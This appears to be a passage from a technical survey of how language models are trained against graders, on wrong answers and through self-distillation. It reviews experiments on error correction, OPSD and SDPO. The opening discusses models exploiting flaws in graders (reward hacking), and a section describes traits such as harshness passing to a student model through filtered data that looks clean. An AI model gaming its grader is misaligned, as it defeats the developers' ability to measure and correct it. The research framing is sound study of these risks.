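*GLM-5* describes a trade-off between three kinds of grader. Fixed rules are precise but can check only what a rule can express. Models that output a score are consistent, but a model in training can more easily exploit superficial patterns in what they reward. Models that generate a written or structured evaluation are harder to exploit but less consistent. *GLM-5* combines all three so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

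The odds calculation suggests why this could help. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.01% of a model's answers and the grader always accepts it. One round of filtering would raise its share only to about 0.02%. If the grader accepts 90% of right answers, the exploit would take about 76 rounds to become as common as they are. If answers must also pass a second grader, which independently accepts 90% of right answers but only half of those that use the exploit, the ratio of exploit answers to right answers falls by about 38% in every round.

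This kind of lock-in comes from both a flaw in the grader and long training against it. If developers used the grader only once, the exploit might stay too rare to matter, but over many rounds even a very rare exploit can take over. Changing the grader between rounds should therefore help, as long as the new one doesn't have the same flaw.

### Traits passed on through data that looks clean

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that contains no visible sign of it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and that researchers call *subliminal learning*. According to the summary in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), models that learned from another model's number sequences or code acquired its traits, even after filtering. Each example can be acceptable by itself while the collection still pushes the model towards the trait. Training causes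 this lock-in, and the filter fails to prevent it.

Kim and Choi tested whether a filter could introduce a trait by itself. A small student model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge scored them. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been either told to love a certain animal, such as elephants, or fine-tuned to prefer it. The student trained with GRPO on its own lists and never saw anything the judge wrote. They compared it with an identical student whose judge preferred a different animal.

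After 80 training steps, the student's preferences had moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment, including some in which it wrote only numbers. The judges tended to give higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or to numbers of a certain size. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, which shows that filtering by those scores caused it.

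The effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the student's choices hardly changed. But Kim and Choi also used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that these preferences could show up in the student's answers too.

No transfer was detected when the judge came from a different family of models, so using an unrelated judge may reduce the risk. But it could also make the filter less useful, since Llama-3 was no better than chance at choosing among Llama-2's summaries.

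## Whether wrong answers are worth training on

Developers usually filter out wrong answers, but they can also train on them. If a model gives 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, its developers can penalise that answer to make it less probable. They can train the model on a solution that reaches 398 and then flags and corrects the mistake. Or they can train it to imitate the whole wrong solution, hoping that most of the working is worth learning. All three methods have worked in some experiments, though the errors often weren't the trained model's own.

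### Penalising wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separately tested two parts of reinforcement learning with an answer key, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. The penalty-only version ignored right answers, so it never trained on a correct solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model could solve after training.

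| Test and number of tries | Before training | Rewarding right answers only | Penalising wrong answers only | GRPO, which does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 try | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| MATH, 256 tries | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| AIME 2025, 1 try | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| AIME 2025, 256 tries | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| AMC, 1 try | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| AMC, 256 tries | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

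Training only on penalties for wrong answers raised pass@1 about as much as GRPO did. At 256 tries, the penalised model matched the untrained one on two tests and beat it on AIME 2025, though only by 16 questions to 14. On all three tests, the model trained only on rewards did worse at 256 tries than it had before training. Its entropy also fell quickly, while the penalised model's stayed close to its starting level.

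A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode that makes it reason at length before answering. With the mode on, it solves 94.5% of MATH problems in one try. The researchers trained the model with the mode off. Penalising wrong answers raised its score to 94.0%, but rewarding right ones brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewards reinforce the model's current way of answering, even when it is capable of a better one.

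### Why equivalent rewards gave different results

These results are puzzling, because the two sets of rewards (1 and 0 versus 0 and −1) differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the average update. The difference in results must come from how real training departs from this average.

One difference is that each update uses only a few samples. Suppose a model has two correct methods for 17 × 24, uses each 45% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 10%. The table shows how one sample changes the scores of method 1, method 2 and the wrong answer, in that order.

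| Sampled answer | Rewarding right answers only | Penalising wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 (45%) | +0.55, −0.45, −0.10 | No change |
| Method 2 (45%) | −0.45, +0.55, −0.10 | No change |
| Wrong answer (10%) | No change | +0.45, +0.45, −0.90 |
| Average | +0.045, +0.045, −0.09 | +0.045, +0.045, −0.09 |

The averages are identical, but every reward for one correct method pushes down the other. If method 1 happens to come up more often, it gains a lead, and over many updates the model may stop using method 2. A penalty raises both methods equally. This model would get all eight attempts right 43% of the time, and the penalty version would then not change it. On problems the model rarely solves, the penalty version has most of this noise instead. But the noise there mainly affects the balance among wrong answers, where losing variety matters less.

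Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation at the level of single tokens. Penalizing a sampled token lowers its probability and raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to how probable they already are. Rewarding it lowers the probabilities of all the alternatives, including ones that would also have led to a right answer.

Repeated updates and *clipping* create further differences. The software collects answers to 1,024 problems and uses them for several updates, so the later updates train on answers from a slightly older model. A correction for this works token by token and is only approximate for a whole answer. Clipping limits how far the model drifts by no longer pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than 20% in the intended direction. When training rewards a token with a probability of 1%, the push stops at 1.2%. A token at 90% never reaches the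 limit, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Clipping therefore restrains rewards for rare tokens but not for common ones, which also narrows the model's range. Penalties can reach the limit whatever the token's starting probability, at 0.8% for the rare token and 72% for the common one.

The training formula also divides each answer's effect on the update by the answer's length, so the constant no longer cancels exactly and the reward version slightly favors short answers. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed.

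The model trained only with penalties got noticeably worse after hundreds of updates. Keeping the full penalty of −1 for wrong answers and adding a small reward of 0.1 for right ones avoided this decline. The updates had the same average direction as in the other versions, but the model reached 76.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem and 56.7% on AIME 2025 with 256 attempts. All these results come from Qwen models that were already strong in mathematics. In a weaker model, penalties might only replace one wrong answer with another.

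### Learning to recover

The case for showing a model how to repair an error comes partly from robotics. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving system trained only on examples of correct driving. On a real road, small errors moved the car off the centre of the lane. The training examples had not shown how to steer back, and the car drifted until it straddled the lane boundary.

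Errors of this kind grow faster than the task does. Suppose a learner has a small chance ε of going wrong at each step and can never get back on course. In a task of T steps, a mistake at the start spoils all T steps, while one in the middle spoils half of them. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore about:

ε × T²/2

A learner that recovers immediately from mistakes averages ε × T wrong steps, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps. If ε is 0.1%, this learner averages 0.01 wrong steps in a task of 10 steps and 0.1 in a task of 100. A learner that can't recover averages about 0.05 and 4.9. Making the task ten times longer therefore multiplies the errors by ten if the learner recovers and by about 90 if it can't.

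In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called *DAgger* (dataset aggregation) to get from the first kind of growth to the second. The learner trains on an expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert marks the right action for each situation the learner reached, including those it reached by mistake. The learner trains again with these corrections added to its data, and the cycle repeats. The learner has to make the mistakes itself because the expert's demonstrations rarely include the situations that the learner's errors lead to.

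The same problem arises when a language model writes a long solution, since each step depends on the ones before. Applying DAgger directly would require an expert to continue from each of the model's half-wrong solutions. A teacher that has been shown the correct solution can partly fill this role. Many researchers have instead inserted artificial errors into correct solutions, which takes less work.

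### Inserting errors and corrections

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on school-style mathematics problems generated by a program. Each problem asks for a quantity that depends on several others, such as the number of backpacks in a school. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. Before some steps, the program inserted a mistake of this kind, then a marker meaning "go back", then the correct step.

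On problems that needed more steps than any in training, a model trained on flawless solutions scored 78%, while a model trained on solutions with a 50% chance of an inserted error at each step scored 94%. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the second model's training data contained fewer problems.

Training on so many errors mostly didn't teach the model to make them. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the errors were spread over many possibilities. In their example, a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. If half the training steps begin with an error, each correct continuation still appears 25% of the time and each wrong one only about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation will be right. If the program had inserted the same error every time, that error would have appeared in 50% of cases and the model would have picked it.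 Excluding the wrong tokens from the training targets would guard against this, but it made little difference here.

Detecting a wrong step was much easier than fixing it. The researchers added a small detector to the model trained on flawless solutions. It was 99% accurate at telling whether each quantity in a problem was ready to be calculated, but it caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Resampling a step whenever the detector reported a mistake raised the model's accuracy by only about two points.

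The timing of the training also mattered. When the researchers trained a model on the corrections after it had learned from error-free solutions, adjusting a small number of added parameters brought no significant improvement. Updating all the parameters helped, but only with a large amount of data.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Wu and colleagues had much less success when they fine-tuned existing models. They taught three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program inserted an error and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before one to four of the correct steps. The models trained on those words and the correct steps, but not on the errors.

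This improved multiplication by less than five percentage points compared with training on flawless solutions alone. On Sudoku, two models improved by about ten points and the third did not improve.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and let the models continue. Some of the errors came from the program, and others were real mistakes by a version of each model trained only on error-free solutions.

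| Model and task | Noticed inserted errors | Noticed real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Models often flagged an error without fixing it. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the real ones. When models flagged a mistake but didn't correct it, they almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

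The inserted errors were realistic in themselves. In 10,000 attempts per case, the multiplication program exactly reproduced at least 95% of a sample of real errors. But the program placed errors at random, often where the model would have had no difficulty. A model's real errors occur where it assigns a higher probability to the wrong step than to the right one. Rechecking the step doesn't change those probabilities, so the model is likely to accept the error or repeat it. An inserted error is easier for the model to notice because it would probably never have written that error there.

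This may also explain part of the contrast with Ye and colleagues, whose inserted and natural errors were all of one kind that a single check could catch. Their models also trained on corrections from the start, and on far more of them. Ye and colleagues didn't test recovery from natural and inserted errors separately, so their model may have improved partly by learning to check whether a quantity was ready to be computed before naming it.

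*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between attempting a correction and succeeding. The researchers pushed models off topic by altering their internal activity as they wrote, a technique called *steering*. For example, a model explaining probability might start writing about body positions. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which an answer starts off topic, admits the mistake and returns to the question. With more of these examples in the training data, the model tried to correct itself more often, but the share of attempts that improved the answer stayed the same.

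The steering continued while the model tried to recover, which may have limited the model's success. In a separate test, a larger model improved its answer in about half of its corrections under steering, but in about 95% when it continued from its off-topic text without steering. The experiment also involved drifting off topic, which is different from reasoning badly. McKenzie and colleagues say it used a single training recipe that may not generalise.

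None of these three experiments trained a model on its own errors. Programs made the errors in two of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the examples in the third. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against DAgger, which depends on the learner's own errors. Wu and colleagues considered using real errors, but they would have needed a verifier that could find the first wrong step, and they wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning that used fewer resources. Their results suggest that the mistakes in training examples need to be in the right places as well as of the right kinds.

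### Imitating a stronger model's wrong solutions

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that training models to imitate wrong solutions worked almost as well as training them to imitate right ones. Yet imitation seems more likely to entrench errors than any other use of wrong answers, because it makes the whole wrong solution more probable. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of these, 22,222 had right answers and 25,778 had wrong ones. They trained other models on one set or the other. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests with the standard training method.

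| Trained model | Before training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these models and two training methods, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the gain from training on right ones. For Llama with the standard method, the figure was only about 79%. The comparison may slightly favour wrong solutions, because there were more of them and they probably covered more of the harder problems.

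The models also improved on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base originally solved about 13% of them. After training on wrong solutions to those problems, it solved 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. If it had mainly memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

But the solutions came from Qwen3-4B, a much better model that had already had further training in reasoning. It answered 46% of these problems correctly, more than three times as often as Qwen3-4B-Base. Even its wrong solutions gave the weaker models examples of how to divide up a problem and work through it at length. Yu and colleagues argue that this way of working matters more than the facts in each solution. In support, they trained two larger models only on problems those models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as when trained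 on a random selection of problems, so learning new answers can't explain much of the gain.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Mistakes* that training on wrong solutions can work better than training on right ones for tasks outside the training subject. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 53.5% on mathematics whether it was trained on right or wrong mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. On general reasoning tests, it averaged 66.2% after training on the wrong solutions and 51.4% after training on the right ones. The researchers suggest that mistakes are more varied than correct solutions and so discourage the model from relying on shortcuts.

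It is unclear how wrong these solutions were. Another model sorted the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions by type of error and put 71% under "evaluation system", a name that suggests a problem with the grading rather than the reasoning. In a second dataset, on general knowledge, that category was much smaller and logical errors were the most common. Models trained on wrong solutions from that dataset scored only about two points higher in mathematics, on average, than models trained on right ones. Here too, a stronger model wrote all the solutions.

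### Imitating the model's own wrong solutions

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few direct tests of training on a model's own wrong solutions. Three models wrote solutions to competition problems, and the researchers trained each model on either its right solutions or its wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on 500 other problems, using the best result from any point in training.

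| Model | Before training | Before training, with four examples in the prompt | Own wrong solutions | Own right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 19% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 35% | 54% | 55% |

Every model did slightly worse when trained on its own wrong solutions than on its right ones, though any one of these differences is small enough that it could be due to chance. For Gemma and Llama, training on wrong solutions was about as effective as putting four worked examples in the prompt. That suggests the models mostly learned what a solution should look like, which they could have learned from a few correct examples.

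Gemma-2-2B reached 19% when trained on wrong solutions from the larger Gemma-2-27B, compared with 15% when trained on its own. A stronger model's failed attempt can contain good steps that the weaker model would rarely have produced, while the weaker model's own failed attempt contains mostly steps it can already take, along with an error it is already inclined to make. The 94.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model should imitate its own mistakes.

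### How much of a wrong solution is sound

The usual explanation for these results is that most steps in a wrong solution are correct. Chandra and colleagues give an example in which a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One solution by Gemma-2-27B correctly split the choices into three cases but counted six options instead of three in two of the cases, so it got 15 instead of 9. Another solution counted one case three times and happened to reach 9. A filter on final answers would keep only the second solution.

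The researchers read 20 wrong solutions by two large models and found only minor problems in 13. They also found bad reasoning in six of 20 solutions with right answers. These samples are small, but a second experiment supports the explanation more strongly. The researchers asked Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false rules, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer.

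| Share of completely flawed solutions | Gemma-2-2B's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training only on flawed solutions left the model below the 12% it had scored before training. A model can evidently tolerate some bad reasoning but does learn from bad reasoning, so ordinary wrong solutions must help because of their good parts. Yu and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to isolated mistakes, since many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct.

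Wrong solutions also help less when a task depends on every step. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver uses given numbers to write an equation with a given result, models trained on Gemma-2-27B's wrong solutions scored 16% to 21%, compared with 34% to 38% for models trained on right ones.

These studies measured accuracy but did not report how often a model repeated the wrong answers it had trained on. Training on a solution that ends in 398 still pushes the model towards 398, even if the rest of the working is good. If the wrong answers to a question are scattered, each gets only a small push, which may be why accuracy rose even on the training problems in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. The risk should be greater when a model imitates its own answers and keeps making the same mistake. If developers have a verifier that can find the wrong step, they can avoid this risk by excluding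 that step from the training targets, as Slinko and colleagues did with failed attempts to fix software.

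## Whether a model can be its own teacher

Leaving a wrong step out of the training targets keeps a model from copying it but doesn't supply the right step. Self-distillation takes the target from the model itself, by training one copy (the student) to match another (the teacher). Both copies see the same input in plain self-distillation, but in the newer *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher also sees a solution or feedback on the student's attempt.

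### When the teacher sees the same input

In the plain form, researchers train a model on labelled examples, then train a fresh copy on the first model's predictions. The copy is often more accurate on new examples, although it has received no new information. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained this for models that fit a curve to data points under a penalty for complicated curves. Each round of training splits the data into separate patterns and multiplies the size of each by:

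d / (d + c)

Here d is large for patterns the model represents easily, such as broad trends, and c is the strength of the penalty. Random errors in the labels mostly produce jagged patterns with a small d. If c is 1, a trend with a d of 9 keeps 90% of its size in each round, while a jagged pattern with a d of 1 keeps half. After three rounds, 73% of the trend remains and 12.5% of the jagged pattern. After 20 rounds, the jagged pattern is gone, but only 12% of the trend remains. In the full analysis, c tends to grow as the targets shrink, and the model eventually predicts zero everywhere.

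Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, calculated both effects for linear regression. In a simple case of their formula, a student that fully copies its teacher has a quarter of the teacher's error from label noise but 2.25 times its error from oversimplifying. Copying therefore helps only when the labels are noisy enough. In their experiments with classifiers, it didn't help when the labels were clean, and it helped more as more labels were corrupted. The calculation assumes that the noise averages out to zero, so it doesn't cover labels that are consistently wrong.

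Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, show what happens to consistent errors. For a classifier trained t times, first on the given labels and then on its own predictions, the output for each example is approximately:

p^t × its own label + (q^t − p^t) × the average label in its true class + (1 − q^t) × an even split

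Both p and q are below 1, and q is larger because examples of the same class resemble each other. The example's own label therefore fades faster than the class average. Suppose there are five classes, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8. Of the cat pictures, 60% have the right label and 10% have each of the four wrong ones. The table follows a cat picture that someone labelled "dog":

| Times trained | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
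|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 57% | 7% |
| 2 | 31% | 36% | 11% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 24% | 19% | 19% |

By the third training, the other cat pictures have outvoted the wrong label. By the tenth, the model can barely tell the classes apart.

If 60% of cat pictures are labelled "dog" and only 10% are labelled "cat", the same arithmetic works against the right answer. The model at first gives a correctly labelled cat picture a 57% probability of being a cat, but by the third training it calls it a dog. Jeong and Chung proved that self-distillation can correct every label only if the right label is more common in its class than any single wrong one. A language model's own errors are often consistent. If it drops a ten in most multiplications like 17 × 24, averaging over them will preserve the error.

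The gains on real images were modest. With 80% of the labels in a 100-class dataset corrupted at random, three rounds of self-distillation raised accuracy from 42.7% to 45.3%. Training the student once on the teacher's two most probable labels, weighted equally, raised it to 47.5%.

### When the teacher sees the solution

A language model trained to match an exact copy of itself on its own attempts would learn nothing, because the two would already assign the same probabilities. On-policy self-distillation makes them differ by changing the teacher's prompt. In OPSD, the version by Zhao and colleagues, the student writes an attempt from the problem alone. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution and asks the teacher to solve the problem in its own way. The student's attempt follows this prompt as if the teacher had written it. At each token of the attempt, training moves the student's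 probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

If S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities the student and teacher give to a token v, the loss at one position is:

loss = Σ T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v))

The sum runs over all possible tokens and is called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two copies agree. Training lowers its average over the whole attempt, which pushes the student's score for each token v by T(v) − S(v).

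Suppose the student has worked out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and is about to add them. Treating each number as one token, the probabilities might be:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push on the student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 60% | 5% | −0.55 |
| 408 | 30% | 94% | +0.64 |
| 418 | 10% | 1% | −0.09 |

The loss here is about 0.93. At the earlier token, 340, the student might give a probability of 98% and the teacher 99%, so the push is only 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the step the student got wrong, even though nobody marked it. A right-or-wrong reward would push 408 up by an average of 0.21 at this point, but only if some of the samples contained 408, whereas the teacher's push doesn't depend on the student sampling the right answer.

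The reference solution makes this a correction. Without it, if the prompts were otherwise identical, the two columns of probabilities would match and every push would be zero. If the reference solution wrongly ended in 398 and the teacher assigned that answer a probability of 94%, training would push 398 up by 0.34 and entrench the error. So a model can supply the detailed feedback itself, but the evidence that 398 is wrong has to come from another source.

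The direction of the comparison also matters, because swapping S and T in the formula weights each correction by the student's own probability. If the student gave probabilities of 95% to 398, 1% to 408 and 4% to 418, the original formula would push 408 up by 0.93 and the swapped one by about 0.07. This may be why the original direction worked better for Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, which rose from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025 within 50 training steps, compared with 37.5% for the swapped version.

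### Learning from error messages

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduce SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which gives the teacher feedback instead of a reference solution. The teacher might see an error message such as "division by zero", or one of the student's successful attempts at the same problem. In one example, a model wrote a short program to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities then differed from the student's at only a few tokens, and those differences showed how to change the range.

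Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO when trained on programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts, two models averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. With SDPO, a model could learn from error messages before it had solved a problem once, and on very hard questions it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as with repeated sampling.

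The researchers also varied the information in the teacher's prompt. Accuracy after training was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with a successful attempt alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to a prompt with both lowered accuracy to 44.5%. It also made the teacher more likely to repeat the mistake, even though the prompt included a successful attempt. When the teacher wrote its own answers, 30% of them produced the same output as the failed attempt, compared with 10% when that attempt wasn't in the prompt.

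When the teacher changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and then training broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, 49.3% with one that slowly followed the student, and 50.6% with one that blended the current model with the original. A model seems to need a teacher that doesn't change as fast as it does, even when the teacher has better information.

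Zhao and colleagues reported smaller gains in competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on three contests:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, best result | OPSD, best result | OPSD after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

The best results come from saved versions chosen by their test scores, which favours both methods. After a fixed 100 training steps, OPSD's gain on the 4B model almost disappears. But OPSD needed only one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

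### Losing the habit of doubt

Including a solution in the prompt also changes how the teacher writes. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model 100 problems it usually got wrong and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

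| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of uncertainty per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its exploratory reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model with the full solution in its prompt has little need to stop and check. Training makes the student, which doesn't have the solution, write as if it did.

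Suppose two kinds of question look alike, but each needs a different method. Before training, the student tries each method 40% of the time and stops to check 20% of the time. The teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, chooses the right method 98% of the time and checks 1% of the time. A student that can't tell the questions apart can only learn the average of the teacher's behaviour, choosing each method 49.5% of the time and checking 1% of the time. When it chooses a method, it is still right only half the time, and it has almost stopped checking.

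Kim and colleagues first tested this by fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers it had written itself. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers unaided, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view. The answers written with the solution in view were about a sixth as long, so the missing steps may explain part of the larger drop.

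On-policy training with SDPO had a similar effect. It cut the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO did better in chemistry because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. A model can answer familiar questions in a confident, compressed style, but on unfamiliar ones it needs to detect when an approach is failing.

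Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, separated the effect of giving the teacher the solution from the effect of the training method. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 37.2% on three mathematics contests before training. Learning from the larger Qwen3-8B raised its average to 39.2%. When the larger teacher was also given the solution, the student fell to 35.0%. It fell to 30.8% when the teacher was a copy of the student that was given the solution. The training attempts had the same length limit in all three cases, so the limit can't explain why adding the solution turned a gain into a loss.

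All five models that Kaur and colleagues trained in thinking mode lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The losses appeared mainly when the models could write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. Where the student had written a word such as "wait", the larger teacher without a solution tended to support it, while the teacher with a solution lowered its probability.

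### Which gains survive a stricter test

By September, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that OPSD helps only under narrow conditions. They trained ten models on mathematics with full solutions, and student and teacher used the same reasoning mode. When training attempts were capped at 256 tokens, five models improved and five got worse. When the cap was 1,024 tokens, four improved, by at most 1.5 points, and six got worse, one by 11.3 points. Weaker models tended to fare better in mathematics.

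The stage of training mattered even more. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.7% after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and further training with OPSD reduced its score to 2.0%. Part of the drop was due to formatting, since the share of answers in the required format fell from 89% to 3%.

Li and colleagues also gave the teacher wrong answers, which should have hurt the student if it were learning from their content. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0% before training, 39.9% after training with correct answers in the teacher's prompt, and 42.2% with wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 58.9% with wrong ones. Both models scored higher with wrong answers than with correct ones, so they evidently weren't learning which answers were right.

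In October, Adhinarta and colleagues found a likely source of OPSD's gains. In the original experiments, the student wrote its training attempts with thinking mode off, while the teacher had it on. The teacher therefore differed from the student in two ways. Adhinarta and colleagues varied them separately and tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off, where it originally scored 19.3%:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
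|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The student improved only when the teacher's thinking mode was on, and it improved most when the teacher had no solution. It had learned to use its thinking mode when that mode was supposed to be off. With thinking on during the test, as in Zhao and colleagues' main results, all six versions scored between 64.5% and 65.3%, up from 63.1% before training. These results are consistent with the calculation for 17 × 24, but they show that the difference between the two prompts can contain much more than the correction, and that training transfers the rest as well.

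SDPO's advantage in programming had a different explanation. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases that check each program. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half the problems out of training altogether. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps:

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
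|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO corrected errors on the problems it trained on, and the new programs passed unseen tests. But little of what the model learned transferred to other tasks. Training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point.

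The researchers also compared the direction of each method's first parameter changes with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, GRPO scored +0.12 and OPSD −0.16. OPSD's direction hardly varied between runs, so averaging over more attempts wouldn't correct the negative score. The measure is only a rough guide, because OPSD with a thinking teacher scored below zero and still raised accuracy with thinking off.

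Self-distillation still takes much less compute. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, OPSD took 0.66 hours of processor time and reached 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 hours and reached 37.1%. On the 8B model, though, OPSD lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO lowered it only to 63.4%. All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models might make better use of the solution, since Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size, but their test used the same problems for training and evaluation.

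### Training from the first wrong step

If the harm comes from copying the teacher's style everywhere, developers could apply the loss only where the student goes wrong. In the attempt at 17 × 24, the student makes no mistake until the final addition. A method that trains from the first wrong step onward would skip the steps that produced 340 and 68 and start at the incorrect sum, 398. This preserves the student's way of working, including its pauses to check, in the steps that were already correct.

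The text after the first error is less useful for training. If an attempt contains "340 + 68 = 398" and goes on "so the answer is", the teacher may give 398 a high probability because it fits the preceding text, even though the teacher's prompt contains the solution. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's predictions agreed more as an attempt went on. When they trained on only 256 tokens of each attempt, the first 256 gave the best accuracy and the last 256 the worst. It may therefore be better to train only on the wrong step, or to cut the attempt off there, correct the step and have the student continue.

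Finding that step is the hard part, because the largest disagreements between teacher and student are often about style. Zhao and colleagues had to cap the effect of stylistic words to keep training stable. Li and colleagues tried restricting the loss to tokens the teacher favoured, or to points where the student was uncertain, but neither helped consistently. A verifier that checks each step would be a better guide, but one is often unavailable.

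Other methods use the verifier's score for the whole answer. Li and colleagues describe SRPO, which applies self-distillation to failed attempts and GRPO to successful ones. In another method, RLSD, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less probable, and the gap between teacher and student determines by how much. In an attempt that reached the right answer, the word "wait" would then become more probable even if the teacher gave it a lower probability than the student did.

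### The teacher and the therapist

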